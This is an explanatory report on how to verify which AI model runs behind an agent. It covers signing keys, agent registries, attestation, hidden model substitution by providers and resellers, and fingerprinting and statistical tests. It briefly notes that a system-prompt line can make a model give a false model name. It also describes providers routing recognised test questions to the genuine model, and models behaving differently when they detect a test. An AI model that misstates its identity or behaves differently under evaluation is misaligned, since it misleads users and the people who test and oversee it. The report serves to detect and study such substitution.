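# Verifying which model is running behind an AI agent

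## What would it mean to know which model is behind an agent?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to decide on actions and carry them out, together with the instructions and tools its builders gave it. Companies now let agents run transactions and exchange messages with other companies' agents. Someone dealing with an agent remotely sees little more than its name, its messages and perhaps a registry entry, none of which shows which model produced the messages. For example, the name of the software company Cursor's new coding model, Composer 2, does not show that it was built on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed this in March 2026, but only after users had spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

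### The parts of an agent

An agent can be separated into its key, its program and instructions, its container, the machine it runs on, and the model. Most checks on these parts rely on hashes. A hash, or digest, is a short value of fixed length that a standard procedure computes from a piece of data. SHA-256, a common procedure, gives 256 bits whether the input is a one-line message or a file of several hundred gigabytes. Changing even one bit of the input in practice changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different inputs with the same digest. Two people whose digests match can therefore be confident that they hold the same file without sending it to each other, but they can't tell from the digests whether the file is any good or whether anyone is running it.

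The agent's key is a pair of keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that goes to everyone. The agent's software computes a signature from a message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact message. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a design for trust between the agents of different organisations in which each agent signs its requests. The agent's identifier is the SHA-256 hash of its public key, and the receiving organisation refuses a request that comes with no key. However, a private key is data, so it can be copied.

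The program is ordinary code that passes text to the model, reads what comes back and calls tools. The model's instructions usually include a system prompt, which is text it receives before every conversation. Operators often ship the program as a container image, a package of files and settings that a machine uses to start a container, which is an isolated running program. Hashing the image gives a digest that identifies it, but the digest does not cover anything the container fetches over the network once it is running, such as a system prompt stored on another server. The program runs on a machine often owned by a cloud company, and whoever controls the machine can normally read its memory and change its files.

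*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a neural network as a web of connected units in which training gives each connection a number, called its weight. These numbers are the model, so changing them makes a different model. Llama-3.1-405B, an openly released model from Meta, has about 405 billion weights, which take up some 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Storing each weight in 8 bits halves that. This rounding, called quantisation, makes a model cheaper to run, but it also produces a different model with a different hash, however similar the answers. Further training changes the weights too, so Composer 2 is a different model from its base, Kimi K2.5. Cursor attributed only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model to the base. A hash can also differ when the weights are the same but saved in another file format, so people who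 want to compare hashes of weights must first agree on exactly what to hash.

The weights may be stored in the container, or the container may load them at start-up. Very often, though, the program sends its questions to another company's API, an interface through which one program uses another over a network, and the agent's operator never sees the weights. Even when the operator has the weights, one file may not be the whole model. LoRAs are small sets of extra weights that alter a model without changing its main file, so a hash of that file alone would not detect them. Omega, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), takes separate measurements (hashes taken before use) of the orchestrating software, the agent's code, the models and the LoRAs.

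### Five claims about one agent

Suppose that an online shop runs an agent that settles refunds with its suppliers. The agent's entry in a public registry holds three values: a public key K, the digest D of its container image, and a fingerprint W, which is a hash of its model's weights. A supplier receives a message offering a refund, and the signature fits K. The supplier would like to conclude that the model it has read about in published tests made the offer. Between the signature and that conclusion lie five separate claims:

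1. The holder of K signed this message.
2. Only software with digest D holds K.
3. That software uses weights W.
4. This answer came from a computation on W.
5. W behaves as it did when somebody tested it.

K is the public key, and to "hold K" means to hold the matching private key. People often treat these claims as the same, but each can be true while the next is false.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, showed how a valid credential can be used by something other than the software that should hold it. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access the site's database, which contained a login token for every registered agent. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, an outsider could use these tokens to post and send messages as any agent on the platform. Fortune (2026) put the number of agents at 1.5 million and quoted Wiz's Gal Nagli as saying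 that the site had no way to distinguish an AI agent from a human with a script. The tokens were not signing keys, but a stolen private key creates the same problem, because the thief's messages carry a valid signature without coming from the agent the key was issued to. The problem can also arise without theft when agents share credentials. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 45.6% for organisations that run their agents on shared API keys.

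Suppose the shop has locked K away so that only a container started from image D can use it. If the program in that image sends each question to an outside API and requests a model by name, D fixes the program, the API's address and the model name. The weights are not in the image, and the API company can replace them without changing D, so claim two holds and claim three fails. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the agent identity mechanisms now in use, from access tokens to signed descriptions of agents, and concluded that they all have this gap, because each authenticates a credential but not the weights or the system prompt. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) makes the same point about security, that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model.

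Claim three is about how an agent is set up and claim four is about a single answer, so claim three can be true when claim four is false. Anthropic's API shows how this can happen without deceit. Several of its Claude models have safety classifiers, filters that can decline a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an option that sends a request declined by Claude Fable 5 to another model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, and gives the developer that model's answer. For about an hour afterwards, requests in the same conversation can go straight to the substitute. The developer has to switch the option on, and the response names the model that answered. An operator who had switched it on and told the supplier "our agent uses Fable 5" would be describing the agent correctly, even though another model had written some of its messages.

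A provider that wished to deceive could do the same silently. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, write the result as a mixture. If a provider sends a share *p* of requests to the promised model and the rest to a cheaper one, then a user who sends the prompt *x* receives the answer *y* with probability

P_mixed(y|x) = p · P_spec(y|x) + (1 − p) · P_alt(y|x),

where P_spec belongs to the promised model and P_alt to the substitute. The closer *p* comes to 1, the harder the mixture is to tell from the real thing. At *p* = 0.9 the statement that the service uses W is mostly true, and one answer in ten comes from something else.

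The difference between claims four and five is everything besides the weights that shapes behaviour. In August 2025 Anthropic deployed a faulty setting to some of its servers, and a few users who had asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the replies. In the same weeks a compiler bug sometimes distorted the step that picks the next word. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes both faults to the serving software. One could object that claim four had already failed, because an answer garbled by that software was not properly computed from W. That depends largely on whether "computed from W" includes the exact arithmetic and the rule for choosing words.

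In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the agent and none in the API, so a check of the model's weights would have found nothing wrong. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug had kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for a long time, and a new line in the system prompt had instructed the model to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words. When engineers removed prompt lines one at a time to see what each did, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

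A later claim does not imply an earlier one either. If an intruder used a stolen copy of K to sign a genuine answer from W, claim four would be true and claim two false, so each claim needs its own evidence.

### Who could lie, and to whom

The supplier in the example is the checker, the party that wants to know which model is behind the agent. It depends on several other parties, each of which controls something it could misreport.

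| Party | What it controls | What it could fake |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The original weights, the published W, often the test results | Results from one set of weights under the hash of another |
| Agent operator | The program, the instructions, usually the private key | A registry entry with D and W while other software or a cheaper model runs |
| Machine owner | Processor, memory, disks | Messages signed with a copied key; a false report of what the machine has loaded |
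| Intermediary | The route between the agent and the model | The promised model's name on another model's answer |
| Registry | The entries | A link between the agent's name and somebody else's key |
| Checker | Its own verdict | A pass or a failure, to third parties, without a real check |

Cai and colleagues use the term "model substitution" for a provider serving a different model from the one it advertises. They list the likely substitutes as a smaller model of the same family, a quantised copy, a fine-tuned variant (one with some further training), or a model from another family. Operators do this mostly for money, deceiving both their customers and the checker, and many systems do little to prevent it. For example, agents that use A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, describe themselves on "agent cards". Otsuka and colleagues note that no third party vouches for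 the model behind a card, even when the card has a valid signature.

An operator may also be the one deceived. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes how inference providers (companies that run models for others), resellers and aggregators now sit between a model's developer and the finished application. All of them have a financial incentive to substitute a smaller or quantised model. The paper cites an audit in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints gave answers statistically incompatible with the weights they were supposed to be serving. The refund agent's operator could register W in good faith, pay for W, and pass on answers from something else. An intruder who has taken K or altered the running program also deceives the operator, along with everyone else.

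Someone with physical access to the machine is harder to defend against, because they can tamper with the hardware that a checker would rely on for a report. This matters most for trusted execution environments, which are parts of a processor that shield a program from the machine's owner.

Many false claims about which model is running are not deliberate. A provider under heavy load may reroute requests to a less busy variant of a model without telling anyone. It may also be wrong about its own service. In the 2025 incidents, Anthropic found that 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, had gone to servers meant for much longer inputs. Its own evaluations had not caught the problem. A method that ties each answer to what actually ran might catch such cases, which a search for dishonesty alone would miss.

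### Why it matters for evaluation

Developers, governments and independent researchers test models for skill and dangerous behaviour, and other people rely on the results. A result applies to a deployed agent only if the agent runs the model that was tested. If it does not, the supplier in the example has read a report about a different system. Cai and colleagues note that hidden substitution also makes benchmarks run through a third party's API unreliable, and that quantisation or fine-tuning may unintentionally change a model's safety. They also describe how a provider that recognises known test questions could send those to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one, so that the tester and the customer get different models from the same address.

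Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, records both the model the tester requested and the model that served each answer, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. A score reported under one model's name alone can mislead whether Anthropic's fallback is on or off. When it is on, some of the answers in a test of Fable 5 may come from Opus 4.8. When it is off, a refusal typically scores zero, which looks the same as a failure at the task.

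Matching weights are necessary for carrying a result over, but not sufficient. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) writes deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the weights, S the scaffolding (the prompt, memory and tools around the model) and C the context of use. Knowing the weights leaves S and C open. In the experiments of *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the interaction between scaffold and benchmark accounted for 1.5% of the variance in safety scores, against 1.9% for the interaction between model and benchmark. Both shares are small, but on that evidence a tester who records the model and ignores the scaffold leaves out a factor of similar importance.

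The software that runs the weights can also change a model's behaviour. A developer may audit a model on one serving system and deploy it on another. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) presents a method for bounding how much the model's behaviour can differ between the two without repeating every test. The paper estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would comply with harmful requests under three deployment systems. The bounds were loose when the model was quantised, so the method helps least with quantisation, which is the change a provider is most likely to make to cut costs.

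Even with the same weights, scaffold and serving software, a model may act differently when it recognises a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) looked for signs of this by comparing how often the model said outright that it was being tested in safety evaluations and in real traffic. The rates were about the same, except in one evaluation of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The report notes that this method is limited because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

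## What does registering a key prove?

Registering a public key for an agent proves that someone who can use the matching private key took part in the registration. How far the rest of the entry can be trusted depends on who checked it, and in the schemes that agents mostly use today, the model name is only the operator's claim.

### From key pair to signed message

Suppose the shop is registering its refund agent for the first time. The agent's software picks a large random number *a*, the private key, and computes the public key K from it. In Ed25519, the signature scheme in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, K = a·B, where B is a fixed, publicly known point on an elliptic curve. Multiplying B by *a* is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from K to *a*.

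The shop sends the registry K, a name for the agent and the model it claims to use. Since K is public, an applicant could have copied it from somebody else's entry. To rule this out, the registry sends a nonce, a fresh random number, and asks the software to sign it together with the registry's own name. To sign a message *m*, the software takes a one-time secret number *r* and computes

R = r·B,  h = hash(R, K, m),  s = r + h·a,

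where the arithmetic for *s* wraps round at a fixed large prime. The signature is the pair (R, s). The registry doesn't know *a*, but it can compute *h* and check that

s·B = R + h·K.

This holds for a genuine signature because s·B = r·B + h·a·B. Someone without *a* has no practical way to find an *s* that fits, and replaying an old signature fails because it fits only the nonce it was made for. If the check succeeds, the registry stores K beside the name and the claimed model.

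That check uses only the public key, the message and the signature. If the registry had asked the software to sign the sentence "this agent runs Fable 5", the signature would have been valid whether or not the sentence was true. The check also doesn't show that the agent's software signed the message, since the operator could have pasted the nonce into another program with access to *a*.

Later the supplier receives an offer of a €500 refund. It looks up K, confirms that the registry has not revoked it, and runs the same check on the offer. The signed text should include the recipient, the time and a number used only once, or an eavesdropper could copy the offer and send it again. In ATI, a certificate replaces the lookup. The shop's certificate authority signs a certificate stating that K belongs to one of the shop's agents. The supplier checks that it accepts this authority, that the authority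 is vouching only for its own organisation, and that the certificate is still valid. The supplier then knows that a holder of K signed the offer and that the shop has vouched for K.

### Who vouches for what

Five schemes follow roughly this pattern. They differ mainly in who vouches for the link between the key and the agent.

| Scheme | Who vouches | For what | Source of any model name |
|---|---|---|---|
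| Web Bot Auth | The agent's provider, through its web domain | The request came from that provider | The provider |
| ERC-8004 | The account that registered the agent | That account controls the entry | The operator's description |
| Signed A2A agent card | Whoever signed the card, usually the operator | Nobody has altered the card since | The operator's description |
| SPIFFE | The organisation running the program | This is a particular program on its machines | The organisation's own label |
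| AWS preview | AWS | This is a particular program in a customer's account | The customer's own label |

Web Bot Auth is a protocol under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force. A provider publishes its public keys on its website, and its agents sign parts of each web request, such as the destination and an expiry time. The receiving site fetches the key and checks the signature. According to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*, this check verifies the provider but not whether the agent's user authorised the action. It doesn't identify the model either, because a provider with several models can sign for all of them with one key.

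ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for agent registries on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Each agent gets a numbered token that belongs to an account, and the token points to a file with the agent's name, description and contact addresses. Anyone can see which account made the entry and when it changed. But the account's owner writes the file, and the proposal's security notes state that the registry can't guarantee the listed capabilities are real or harmless. Two other registries hold client feedback and the results of outside checks. An outside check could in principle cover the model, but any assurance would then come from the checker's evidence, not the registration.

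An A2A agent card is a structured file that lists an agent's skills and how to authenticate to it. Otsuka and colleagues rate A2A as only a partial solution to agent identity because the card's signature protects little beyond the card's integrity, leaving gaps around the lifetime and scope of access tokens. Any model name on the card is still an unverified claim by the operator.

Under SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, a service on the machine inspects each process that asks for an identity. It checks properties that can include the container image the process started from, and issues a short-lived certificate only if they match a rule. Otsuka and colleagues consider SPIFFE the most mature option for authentication, but note that it authenticates the container and not the content. The shop normally runs this service and writes the rules itself, so a supplier who accepts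 the certificate is still relying on the shop's account of its own machines.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) had put a version of this into preview by December 2026. Programs on AWS get their permissions from "roles", and several agents may share one role, which makes them hard to tell apart in access rules and logs. In the preview, Biometric Update reports, AWS assigns each program an identity using attestation information from the AWS service that runs it. The identity is a signed token or certificate that follows the SPIFFE specification, so outside services can check it too. The preview covers AgentCore, AWS's platform for agents, and AWS's service for running containers with Kubernetes. According to *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026), AWS compares the program's attributes with a template before issuing the identity.

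This is better evidence than a self-signed card because the shop can't simply write the answers, but how much better depends on which attributes go into the template. SPIRL's *AWS Web Identity Token*, the documentation of a commercial SPIFFE service, gives an example that uses an earlier kind of token that AWS (2025) introduced to identify programs to outside services. The example identity combines the customer's account number with an "environment" tag that the customer attached to the role. A customer could add a "model" tag in the same way, and the signed identity would then contain whatever the customer had typed.

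AWS's involvement also depends on where the agent runs. AWS's *understanding agent identities*, which predates the preview, explains that AgentCore creates an identity automatically when a customer deploys an agent on it, but the customer creates the identity by hand for an agent hosted elsewhere. If the shop ran the agent on its own servers, AWS would therefore be vouching for an entry the shop had made. Even when AWS hosts the agent, it supplies both the service and the evidence about it. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, argued in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026) that when one provider supplies much of the infrastructure, the agent software and the security controls, customers still need ways to test whether the controls work.

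### False claims with valid signatures

There are at least four ways for the model claim to be false while the supplier's check of K succeeds every time.

The simplest is for the operator to swap the model. The shop registers W honestly, but in a busy month somebody edits one line of configuration to send the agent's questions to a cheaper model. The key, certificate and registry entry stay the same. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* tested this in a simulated federation of organisations by replacing the approved model with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old OpenAI model. Checks on the key and certificate didn't stop the swap in any of 75 trials. The substitute's conduct didn't reveal the swap either, because it did the task it was given. When the system also compared the running model with the approved one, it stopped every attempt.

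That last result does not solve the problem, because the simulation ran in a single process in which nobody lied about the running model. In the software released with the paper, the calling agent's own host supplies the report, so it would reveal a careless change by an honest operator, but a dishonest operator could falsify it.

Someone can also copy the key to another machine. How easy this is depends on the kind of credential. Many agents identify themselves with an API key, which is effectively a password sent with each request, so it is as exposed to theft as Moltbook's login tokens were. A private signing key is safer because it isn't sent with the message, but it is usually still a file, and the operator may have a good reason to copy it. Otsuka and colleagues point out that one agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances. If the shop puts the same key on twenty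 servers and one of them still has last year's model, the supplier can't tell which server signed the offer. Agents that share a key are also indistinguishable, even when they do different jobs and use different models.

The refund agent could forward the supplier's message to another company's agent and sign whatever comes back, without anyone copying or moving K. The registered software would still do the signing, but a different model would decide on the refund. A fresh nonce doesn't help, since the agent can sign the nonce itself and forward only the question. Forwarding isn't necessarily dishonest, since A2A is partly meant for delegating tasks. Kurtz and Krawiecka note that these delegations currently lack records that others could verify cryptographically. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026) reports that AWS plans to give every agent and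 sub-agent its own identity, which would help a customer trace a task among its own agents within its cloud. The supplier would still not see the forwarding if the shop's agent called a service outside that cloud.

Finally, the model field may have been false from the start. The shop proves possession of K, types in the name of a model it has never used, and the registry stores both. A signature can make this worse, because a reader may assume that the registry checked everything it signed. The same risk exists when nobody intends to deceive. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, describes a way to tell an engineer's actions on AWS from those of a coding agent on the engineer's laptop. Coding agents leave identifying values in the settings they pass to other programs (Claude Code, for example, sets CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID), and an identity service can put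 this information into a signed token that ends up in AWS's logs. This works well for agents that aren't trying to hide, which Steele thinks is generally the case. But any program on the laptop could set the same value, and if the identity service relied on that value alone, the token's signature would still be valid. Steele therefore treats finding the label and proving it to a distant identity service as separate problems.

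### What better key management fixes

Most of the usual advice about keys addresses copying. Rotation means replacing keys regularly, so that a stolen one soon stops working. In the AWS preview, 林 reports, tokens last for at most an hour and certificates for 12 hours by default. A related approach keeps the long-lived secret away from the agent. ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場* describes another AWS preview, in which a broker stores the original credentials for outside services. For services that use the OAuth authorisation standard, the broker gives the agent only short-lived tokens. A thief who copies one of these tokens has little time to use it. But an intruder who remains on the machine can keep requesting new ones, and a shop that has swapped its model will keep receiving new credentials.

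Revocation stops a key from working once somebody knows that something is wrong. In the ATI simulation, refusing requests from a revoked partner organisation raised the share of attacks stopped from 37% to 93%, and in most of the remaining trials the judges had returned no verdict. The simulation didn't test revoking a single agent. The hard part is usually noticing the problem. A stolen key may show up as strange activity, but a swapped model can keep doing the same work under the same key for months. Revocation also doesn't settle who signed earlier messages. If a thief took K on Monday and the shop revoked it on Thursday, an offer signed on Tuesday could have come from either of them, and a thief can write any date into a message.

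Keeping the key in a security chip is the strongest protection against copying, because the chip signs messages without releasing *a*. That would rule out a second machine with its own copy of K. It would not stop an intruder who controls the agent's program from sending messages to the chip for signing, and it does not protect against a swapped model, a forwarded request or a false entry. Keys created inside protected hardware can also be tied to particular software, but this requires remote attestation as well as the chip.

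### Why keys are still worth having

I think the usefulness of registering a key depends on what the supplier wants to know. If it mainly wants its €500, the key may matter more than the model. Otsuka and colleagues observe that an AI agent has no legal personhood and that its identity derives from a person or organisation. Somebody with a complaint therefore has to find that person or organisation. The supplier can use K to find the shop, but not W, because every company that runs the same model has the same W.

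Signatures also make it harder for the shop to go back on an offer. If the shop denies making one, the supplier can produce the signed text, and the shop must either honour it or explain how somebody else used its key. This works better the more exactly the signed text describes the deal. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* describes a design by Indicio, a company that sells digital credentials, in which a signed mandate binds the amount, the counterparty and the transaction so that nobody can reuse it for another purchase. ATI adds a log in which each entry is signed and contains the hash of the entry before it, so a later edit breaks the chain. An agent then can't deny a logged action, provided nobody has stolen the organisation's signing key.

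Keys also help inside the operator's organisation. The identity company Okta sells a registry that ties each agent to a human owner and lets an administrator deactivate the agent in one action, according to Biometric Update's *Okta pushes vendor-neutral identity governance for AI agents*. An administrator who sees an agent issuing absurd refunds can shut off its access before investigating the model.

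Reputation is a real but weaker benefit. Suppliers can record whether K's holder paid the refunds it promised, and ERC-8004 has a registry for this kind of feedback. But anyone can generate a new key in a fraction of a second, so a bad record means little if its owner can start again for free, and one operator can use many keys to praise itself. Registries can make this harder by charging for entries or by tying each one to a verified company. Even an accurate record is about the key's holder rather than the model. If the shop replaces its model after paying two hundred refunds, K will still have that record, though the supplier will have no experience of the new model.

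## Can a model be recognised from its answers?

A supplier who doubts the model name in the shop's registry entry can question the agent and study its answers. These tests often catch a provider that serves a plainly different model, but they can't establish that an answer came from the weights W. They also work poorly when the model has changed only slightly, the substitution is partial or the provider recognises the test.

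Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, ran several such tests on what they call "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of which had been peer reviewed. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where OpenAI and some other developers restrict access.

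The researchers examined three of the resellers in depth, calling them A, E and H, and tested the same eight models at each. Eleven of the resulting 24 endpoints (45.83%) failed a fingerprint test. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Under one jailbreak, the same model had a harmfulness score of 0.90 at Google and about 0.67 at the resellers, so a safety researcher using a reseller would have reported the model as safer than it is. Price had no visible relation to lost accuracy, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule one out.

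### Different behaviour, evidence and proof

Zhang and colleagues caution that the fall on MedQA shows only that the resold service behaves differently from the official one. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers, and the researchers guess that the resellers served the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. The three services also matched Google's answers at almost the same rate, between 49.57% and 49.65%, which suggests a common cause, but the researchers could not identify one.

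The researchers count a fingerprint as evidence of substitution only when it matches another specific model. They don't call this proof, because fingerprint matches are probabilistic. When a seller offers one model and the fingerprint points to another, they call it a "deceptive model claim", but they use the term without making any claim about the seller's intent.

### Asking, classifying and fingerprinting

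The simplest test is to ask the agent which model it runs on. The reply depends on the model's training text and on the system prompt, which the provider writes. Cai and colleagues found that an instruction in the system prompt was enough to defeat identity questions. A provider selling a cheap model as W only has to add one line telling the model to answer with W's name.

A checker who has collected ordinary answers can train a text classifier on them instead. The classifier learns each candidate model's habits of wording and layout from labelled samples, then assigns each new answer to the most likely model. This can work when the candidates come from different developers, but it fails to distinguish a model from its quantised copy. When Cai and colleagues tried this, their classifiers were right close to 50% of the time, about the same as guessing.

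Active fingerprinting learns more from each question by using prompts designed to draw different answers from different models. LLMmap, the tool in the CISPA audit, converts the answers to such prompts into a point in a mathematical space and compares it with the points of known models in a database. It then reports the nearest model and the distance to it. The checker therefore needs to be able to choose the prompts it sends and to have sample answers from every candidate model.

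The table gives the nearest model that LLMmap found at each reseller. "Distant" marks a correct match whose distance from the reference was more than 1.25 times the official service's distance.

| Model sold | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Correct | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Correct |
| GPT-5-mini | Correct, distant | Correct | GPT-5 |
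| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct, distant | Correct | Correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Correct, distant | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Correct | DeepSeek-Chat |

Some of these mismatches look like cost-cutting. Services A and H sold DeepSeek-Reasoner, which works through a problem before answering, but LLMmap matched both services' models to DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't. Service A's model scored 38.89 percentage points below the official figure on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. LLMmap also matched service H's GPT-4o-mini to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B separately, it scored 42.93% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, against 44.61% for the real GPT-4o-mini. A customer who checked only GPQA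 probably wouldn't have noticed a difference, but on AIME Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44%.

Other mismatches are harder to believe. A reseller trying to save money would not serve GPT-4o to customers who had paid for GPT-4o-mini, or GPT-5 to those who had paid for GPT-5-mini. LLMmap also identified the "GPT-5" at services A and E as GLM-4-9B, a model about the size of Qwen2.5-7B, yet both endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on AIME. The researchers acknowledge that such a small gap is surprising, and suggest that a substitute may perform about as well as the claimed model on standard tasks. It seems at least as likely that LLMmap misidentified the substitute. It reports the nearest model in its database, and these two endpoints were at distances of 20.88 and 23.50, compared with 13.14 for the official GPT-5. The resellers may have been running a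 model that was not in the database, or sending mathematics questions to a different model. The eleven failures are better evidence that something was wrong than of which models were running.

Zhang and colleagues also measured LLMmap's error rates on six endpoints they built, three honest and three with a swapped model. The tool wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the swaps. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one failure on average, so chance does not explain the eleven failures. But a single flag is weaker evidence than these rates suggest. If one seller in ten swaps models, then among 1,000 sellers the tool would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that do and wrongly flag 27 of the 900 that don't, so about a fifth of its flags would be false. The test swaps were also complete substitutions between models already in its database, so the tool would probably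 miss a quantised copy more than 5% of the time.

Response times are another clue, and anyone can record them. The researchers compared each reseller's endpoint with the official service on two benchmarks, and in about 35% of the 48 comparisons the reseller's times varied more than twice as much. A service that switches between models would produce this pattern, but so would one that often retries failed requests.

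### Comparing two sets of answers

A two-sample test doesn't try to name the model. It checks whether two sets of answers plausibly came from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced this approach for model APIs. The checker sends the same prompts repeatedly to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets:

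MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)].

Here P is the trusted model's distribution of answers and Q is the API's. The answers x and x′ are two independent draws from P, y and y′ are two from Q, E is the average over such draws, and k measures how similar two answers are. The formula compares the similarity of answers drawn from the same distribution with the similarity between an answer from P and one from Q.

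Suppose the prompt allows only "approve" or "reject", and k is 1 when two answers agree and 0 when they don't. The trusted model approves 80% of the time and the API 60%. Two trusted answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two API answers with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and a trusted answer and an API answer with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. MMD² is then 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. It would be zero if both sides ran the same model in the same way.

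With a limited number of answers, the estimate is rarely zero even for an honest provider, so the checker has to know how large a value chance could produce. One way to find out is to pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets, recompute MMD², and repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value at least as large as the original, the checker concludes that the two sources differ.

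Real answers are much longer than one word. Llama 3 chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from a list of 128,256, so two answers of 250 tokens will almost never be identical, and a k that only counts exact matches would be useless. Gao and colleagues used a measure related to the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two texts differ. With an average of ten answers per prompt, their test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against various alterations. The audit mentioned earlier, in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints failed, used this test on Llama models in the summer of 2024. A failure doesn't identify the cause, but Gao and colleagues mention quantisation, fine-tuning and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text) as possible reasons.

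Zhang and colleagues found that the test missed 18.67% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 4.67% of honest cases on the six endpoints with known models. Its result can also depend on the questions asked. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it found no difference at any of the three resellers on AIME maths problems, but found a difference at all three on harmful requests.

The test quickly becomes weaker when the provider substitutes only some requests. If a share *p* of requests still goes to the promised model, MMD² is (1 − *p*)² times its value for a complete swap. In the example above, a provider that sends a fifth of requests to the substitute would approve 76% of the time, and MMD² would drop from 0.08 to 0.0032. The checker would need roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the difference, and about 100 times as many if the provider substituted one request in ten. Cai and colleagues observed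 the same loss of power in their experiments when the provider substituted 20% of requests.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, reduce the number of API requests by generating most of the answers on the checker's own machine, which requires a genuine copy of the weights. The checker sends each prompt to the API only once and generates, say, 99 answers to the same prompt locally. The checker then scores all 100 answers, for example by the probability the local model assigns to their wording, and notes where the API's answer ranks. If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so over many prompts the ranks should spread out evenly. If it runs a different model, the ranks will tend to bunch up.

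This can work even when only some requests go to a substitute. Suppose one request in ten goes to a model whose answers always rank in the top tenth. Over 200 prompts, about 38 answers would land in the top tenth, compared with about 20 from an honest provider, and an excess that large would very rarely occur by chance. A quantised copy would shift the ranks much less. Zhu and colleagues report that, with a limited number of requests, their test detects quantisation, harmful fine-tuning and complete substitution more reliably than earlier methods. But the supplier can run this test only if the developer has released the weights. For a closed model such as GPT-5, the best available reference is the developer's own API.

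### Token probabilities

At each step, a model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks one. Some APIs return the logarithms of these probabilities, called logprobs. A single logprob carries more information than a word. If the trusted model gives "approve" a probability of 0.80 and an altered copy gives it 0.79, both will usually answer "approve", and a checker who sees only the answers would need thousands of them to notice the difference.

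Chauvin (2026), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describes a method for monitoring a model through its log probabilities (logprobs). The checker repeatedly sends a short prompt, requests a single token of output, and averages the returned logprobs. A later change in the averages suggests that the model has changed. According to Chauvin, the method detects a change as small as one step of fine-tuning and costs a thousandth as much as existing methods.

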